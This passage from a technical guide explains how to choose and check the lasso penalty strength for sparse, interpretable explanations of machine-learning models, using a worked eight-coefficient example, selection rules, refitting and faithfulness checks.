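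The studies disagree partly because Huysmans and colleagues tested performance while the other two studies collected opinions. But the students' answers suggest that familiarity matters too. Readers who know a subject can use extra terms to connect a prediction to other things they know, so a very short list may leave out what they need to judge it. A shorter list gives readers who are new to the subject less to look up, but they still have to find out what the remaining terms mean, and a definition or an example will probably help more with that than removing another term.

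## How should the penalty strength be set and the result checked?

Experiments with readers can suggest how long an explanation may be, but an analyst still has to pick a value of λ, and that value determines which terms appear. The best value depends on the aim, because the λ that predicts best usually keeps too many variables. The work has five steps:

1. Put the variables on a common scale.
2. Fit the model at many values of λ, from one so large that no term survives to one close to zero.
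3. Choose λ by a rule stated in advance.
4. Refit the selected terms without the penalty if anyone will read the sizes of the coefficients.
5. Test the result, preferably on data that played no part in the earlier steps.

Stating the rule in advance matters because an analyst who tries penalty strengths until the list looks sensible will get a plausible explanation whether or not it is faithful.

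### Scaling and the path

The usual way to put variables on a common scale is to subtract each one's mean and divide by its standard deviation, as Wong and colleagues did with the features of their image networks. This still favours common conditions over rare ones, as in the earlier example, but much less than leaving the variables unscaled. To enter the model, a condition that affects 1% of patients needs an effect about five times as large as that of a condition that affects half of them, compared with about 25 times as large without rescaling.

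For SpLiCE, Bhalla and colleagues scaled each centred embedding to length 1. Otherwise, a word with a longer embedding could, with a smaller weight, contribute as much as other words and so add less to the penalty.

The path starts at the smallest λ that sets every coefficient to zero. If the loss is half the mean squared error, this λ is the largest absolute covariance between any variable and the outcome. Wong and colleagues reduced λ to a thousandth of that value in 100 steps, each about 7% below the last, and started each fit from the previous solution. For 50,000 small images with 2,048 features each, their solver took 33 minutes on a GPU, while a standard program took nearly 13 hours on a CPU.

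The order in which features enter the regularisation path may give a rough idea of their usefulness, but an irrelevant feature can enter first, as x₃ did in Zhao and Yu's example.

### Eight coefficients

Suppose eight predictors are orthonormal, meaning uncorrelated and on the same scale, so the lasso soft-thresholds each least-squares estimate separately. The true coefficients are 5, 3 and six zeros. The least-squares estimates are 5.3, 2.8, 1.1, −0.9, 0.6, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The error in the table is the sum of the squared differences between the estimated and true coefficients, which is proportional to the avoidable part of the prediction error on new data:

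| λ | Terms kept | False terms | Error of the lasso | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 1.06 | 2.51 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 0 | 2.33 | 0.13 |
| 3.0 | 1 | 0 | 16.29 | 9.09 |

The lasso predicts best at a λ of about 0.54, where it keeps three false terms. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1.1 removes them, which lowers the error by 0.53, but also shrinks the two real coefficients further, which raises the error by 1.80. Shrinkage is therefore why the best λ for prediction keeps false terms. Refitting the two terms that remain at λ = 1.1 removes the shrinkage and cuts the error from 2.33 to 0.13.

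Refitting at λ = 0.5, by contrast, restores the three false terms to their full size and raises the error from 1.06 to 2.51. An analyst who chooses λ for prediction and then refits can therefore end up with a worse model than the original lasso fit.

Yu and Feng (2013), in *Modified Cross-Validation for Penalized High-Dimensional Linear Regression Models*, also blame shrinkage for most of the false variables that cross-validation selects. *Leave-one-out cross-validation is risk consistent for lasso* (2012) cites a proof that choosing λ by prediction accuracy does not consistently recover the true support, even when the predictors are orthogonal. Vidaurre and colleagues write in their survey that prediction needs a larger λ than variable selection does, but this is apparently a slip, since they warn in the same paragraph that the λ chosen for prediction includes irrelevant variables.

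The example is also easier than most real data, because every real variable has a larger estimate than every false one. If a third real variable had an estimate of 0.8, any λ high enough to remove the false variable with an estimate of 1.1 would also remove this real one, and refitting could not bring it back.

### Rules for choosing λ

Cross-validation is the most common way to set the penalty strength λ. *A Survey of Tuning Parameter Selection for High-dimensional Regression* (Wu and Wang, 2019) describes the usual version, which splits the data at random into five or ten parts. For each λ, the analyst fits the lasso on all but one part, measures its error on the part left out, repeats this for every part and averages the errors. The simplest choice is the λ with the lowest average error, and it works well for prediction. *On Cross-Validated Lasso* (Chetverikov, Liao and Chernozhukov, 2016)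 proves that the resulting model's error shrinks almost as fast as possible as the sample grows, even with more variables than observations.

The one-standard-error rule allows slightly worse predictions in order to select fewer terms. Suppose the lowest cross-validated error is 10.0, with a standard error of 0.6. The rule then picks the largest λ whose error is at most 10.6. In Wu and Wang's example, this gave a notably sparser model with a similar error. But the size of the allowance, 0.6 here, depends on how precisely the analyst has measured the prediction error, not on the number of false terms, so the rule reduces false terms without guaranteeing their removal.

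Information criteria avoid splitting the data. They add a charge for each non-zero coefficient to a measure of misfit. If the noise variance σ² is known, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) picks the λ that minimises

residual sum of squares + 2σ² × number of non-zero coefficients

and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 with the natural logarithm of the number of observations, which is 4.6 for 100 observations. Counting the non-zero coefficients is legitimate here because, as *Tuning parameter selection in econometrics* (2024) notes, their number is an unbiased estimate of the lasso's degrees of freedom.

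In the eight-coefficient example, the estimates have a mean squared error of 0.35. With σ² set to that value and 100 observations, AIC is lowest at λ = 0.4, which keeps three false terms, while BIC is lowest at λ = 1.1, which keeps none. BIC is only slightly higher for a model with two false terms, because the misfit includes the shrinkage of the real coefficients. Yu and Feng report that shrinkage also makes both criteria tend to select too many variables when there are many candidates. They mention an extended BIC, whose penalty on model size also grows with the number of candidates.

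A fourth approach derives λ from theory. Wu and Wang explain that λ should exceed the covariance of every variable with the noise, so that noise alone rarely brings a variable in. With n observations, p standardised variables and normal noise of standard deviation σ, a λ of

2σ × √(log p / n)

achieves this with a probability of at least 1 − 2/p. In the units of the example the formula gives 1.7, which keeps exactly the two real terms but shrinks them so much that the error is 5.6. It also requires σ, which is hard to estimate when there are many variables. The square-root lasso, which replaces the squared-error loss with its square root, allows a choice of λ that does not depend on σ.

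The analyst can also fix the number of terms. In the example, a budget of two selects only the real terms, but a budget of four adds two false ones. A budget limits how much the reader has to take in but does not show which terms are real. *lassopack* (2019) describes software that offers cross-validation, information criteria and theoretical values of λ, and advises choosing among them according to whether the aim is prediction or identifying the model.

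If the aim is to identify the right terms, it makes sense to cross-validate the refitted models instead of the shrunken ones. In the example, this would favour λ = 1.1, which has an error of 0.13 after refitting, over λ = 0.5, which has an error of 2.51. Yu and Feng's modified cross-validation applies the same idea by subtracting an estimate of the error that shrinkage adds. They also use most of the data for validation, whereas ten-fold cross-validation uses 90% for fitting. A needless variable adds little error to a model fitted on plenty of data, so a small validation set can easily fail to reveal it.

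### Rules in published explanations

Interpretability researchers often use simpler rules. Wong and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data and chose the sparsest last layer whose accuracy on that data was within 5% of the best. They call the 5% threshold illustrative and say it can vary with the application. It seems reasonable for finding faults, since a slightly less accurate model can still reveal a bias, but a hospital might not accept that loss of accuracy.

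Oikarinen and colleagues kept 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class in their label-free concept models because they found that decisions were still interpretable at this level and accuracy was good. This range amounted to 0.7% of the weights in the model with the most concepts and about 15% in those with the fewest. The number of weights per class is more useful than the percentage to someone reading the explanation of one class.

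Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 concepts per image for SpLiCE, although the λ of about 0.2 to 0.3 in their main experiments gave slightly shorter lists. They justify the limit with Ramaswamy and colleagues' study of concept lists and with linguistic studies in which people described objects with up to 20 properties. These studies don't show how many concepts CLIP uses to represent an image.

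*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains a scene classifier with a sparse logistic regression on labelled attributes such as "sky" and "floor". To choose λ, the researchers plotted the share of the classifier's predictions that the regression matched against the number of non-zero coefficients, and picked the point where the curve bent and further coefficients added little. This rule takes faithfulness into account directly, but locating the bend can require judgement, and the curve can level off while the explanation still misses most of the model's behaviour.

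### Refitting and the relaxed lasso

The relaxed lasso, described earlier, lets the analyst refit only partly. Its coefficients are

γ × lasso coefficients + (1 − γ) × refitted coefficients

with γ between 0 and 1. According to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022), Meinshausen proposed the method in 2007 both to reduce the number of noise variables that the lasso selects under cross-validation and to correct the shrinkage. The eight coefficients show how one method can do both. If the analyst tunes λ and γ together for prediction, the best combination has a λ of at least 1.1 and a γ close to zero, because a high λ no longer forces the real coefficients to shrink.

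Tuning γ adds little computation. Hastie and colleagues computed solutions for 100 values of λ, with ten values of γ each, in under a hundredth of a second on a problem with 500 observations and 100 variables. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) still uses the relaxed lasso as its main benchmark among methods that correct the lasso's bias.

But refitting corrects only the sizes of the terms. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) points out that the relaxed lasso uses the variables the lasso selected, so it generally repeats the lasso's selection mistakes. Refitting on the same data also leaves ordinary p-values invalid, for the reasons given earlier.

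### Checks

Once λ is set, the analyst can test the explanation in several ways:

| Check | How to do it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Repeat the whole procedure on random halves of the data | Terms that depend on which observations were in the sample |
| A second seed | Repeat the training or sampling with different random numbers | Terms that depend on a random start |
| A random baseline | Replace the learned or named directions with random ones | High scores that need no meaningful terms |
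| Held-out faithfulness | Compare the explanation's predictions with the model's on new inputs | Behaviour that the explanation misses |
| Intervention on a selected term | Change or remove the term and run the model again | Terms that go along with the output but do not affect it |
| Neighbouring values of λ | Compare the terms at slightly higher and lower values | Terms that owe their place to the exact λ |

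Each resample should repeat the choice of λ. Resampling, like stability selection, cannot catch a false variable that the lasso selects in almost every sample. A lasso has no random start, but its result can still depend on the seed, because cross-validation splits the data at random and a different split can lead to a different λ. For a trained network, similar accuracy across seeds does not show that the runs rely on the same concepts. The label-free concept model's accuracy on ImageNet had a standard deviation of only 0.05 percentage points over three runs, but it could have been just as small if each run had relied on different concepts.

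A random baseline is informative only if the score depends on meaning. SpLiCE's vocabulary often did no better than random directions at reconstructing embeddings, but it did much better at zero-shot classification. For concept models and SAEs, the equivalent baselines are the random concepts and partly frozen SAEs described earlier.

Held-out faithfulness should be compared with a ceiling. Ramaswamy and colleagues estimated one by fitting a linear layer on the classifier's own features, using the same images as for the explanation. When the classifier only had to distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes, six attributes matched 95.7% of its predictions, close to the ceiling of 97.7%. With 16 categories, 29 attributes matched only 46.2%, against a ceiling of 78.0%. The match also varied widely between categories. The explanation identified 99% of the images that the classifier had labelled as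 homes or hotels, but none of those in seven other categories.

Another test of faithfulness is to remove the terms the explanation cites. Without the ten largest weights for each class, Wong and colleagues' sparse ImageNet layer fell to 10.84% accuracy, while the dense layer still reached 55.22%.

An intervention should include a control, an output that ought to stay the same. Bhalla and colleagues trained linear classifiers on SpLiCE's descriptions of celebrity photographs, then removed the weights for glasses. Accuracy for glasses fell from 88% to 59%, but accuracy for gender also fell, from 89% to 85%. The terms for glasses evidently carried some information about gender too, which the drop in accuracy for glasses alone would not have shown.

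The easiest check is to compare the selected terms with those at neighbouring values of λ, where the analyst has already fitted the model. In the eight-coefficient example, moving λ from 0.5 to 0.65 removes one of the five terms and raises the error only from 1.06 to 1.11, so there is little reason to prefer either list. *Safe preselection in lasso-type problems by cross-validation freezing* (2012) shows some cross-validation curves that are almost flat around the minimum, and others with two nearly equal minima that select different variables. In such cases, showing both lists, or only the terms they share, is more honest than presenting one as the answer.

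### What to report

A list of terms and coefficients is not enough for a reader to judge an explanation. The reader also needs to know:

- how the analyst scaled the variables and which candidates the penalty could choose from;
- the rule for λ, the value it gave, and how many other rules or settings the analyst tried;
- whether the coefficients are shrunken or refitted;
- how well the explanation matches the model on new inputs, with a ceiling, a random baseline and the results for each class;
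- how often each term returned under resampling, new seeds and neighbouring values of λ;
- which interventions the analyst ran, including those that failed.

The final test should use separate data from those used to choose λ, since the best of 100 validation scores is partly due to luck. Ramaswamy and colleagues used 60% of their images to fit the explanation, 20% to choose λ and 20% for the reported results. A list of the main attributes can mislead on its own. In their results, the main attributes for "mountains/desert/sky" were "wall", "mountain" and "building", which makes sense if walls and buildings count against the category, but the explanation correctly identified none of the images that the classifier had put in that category.
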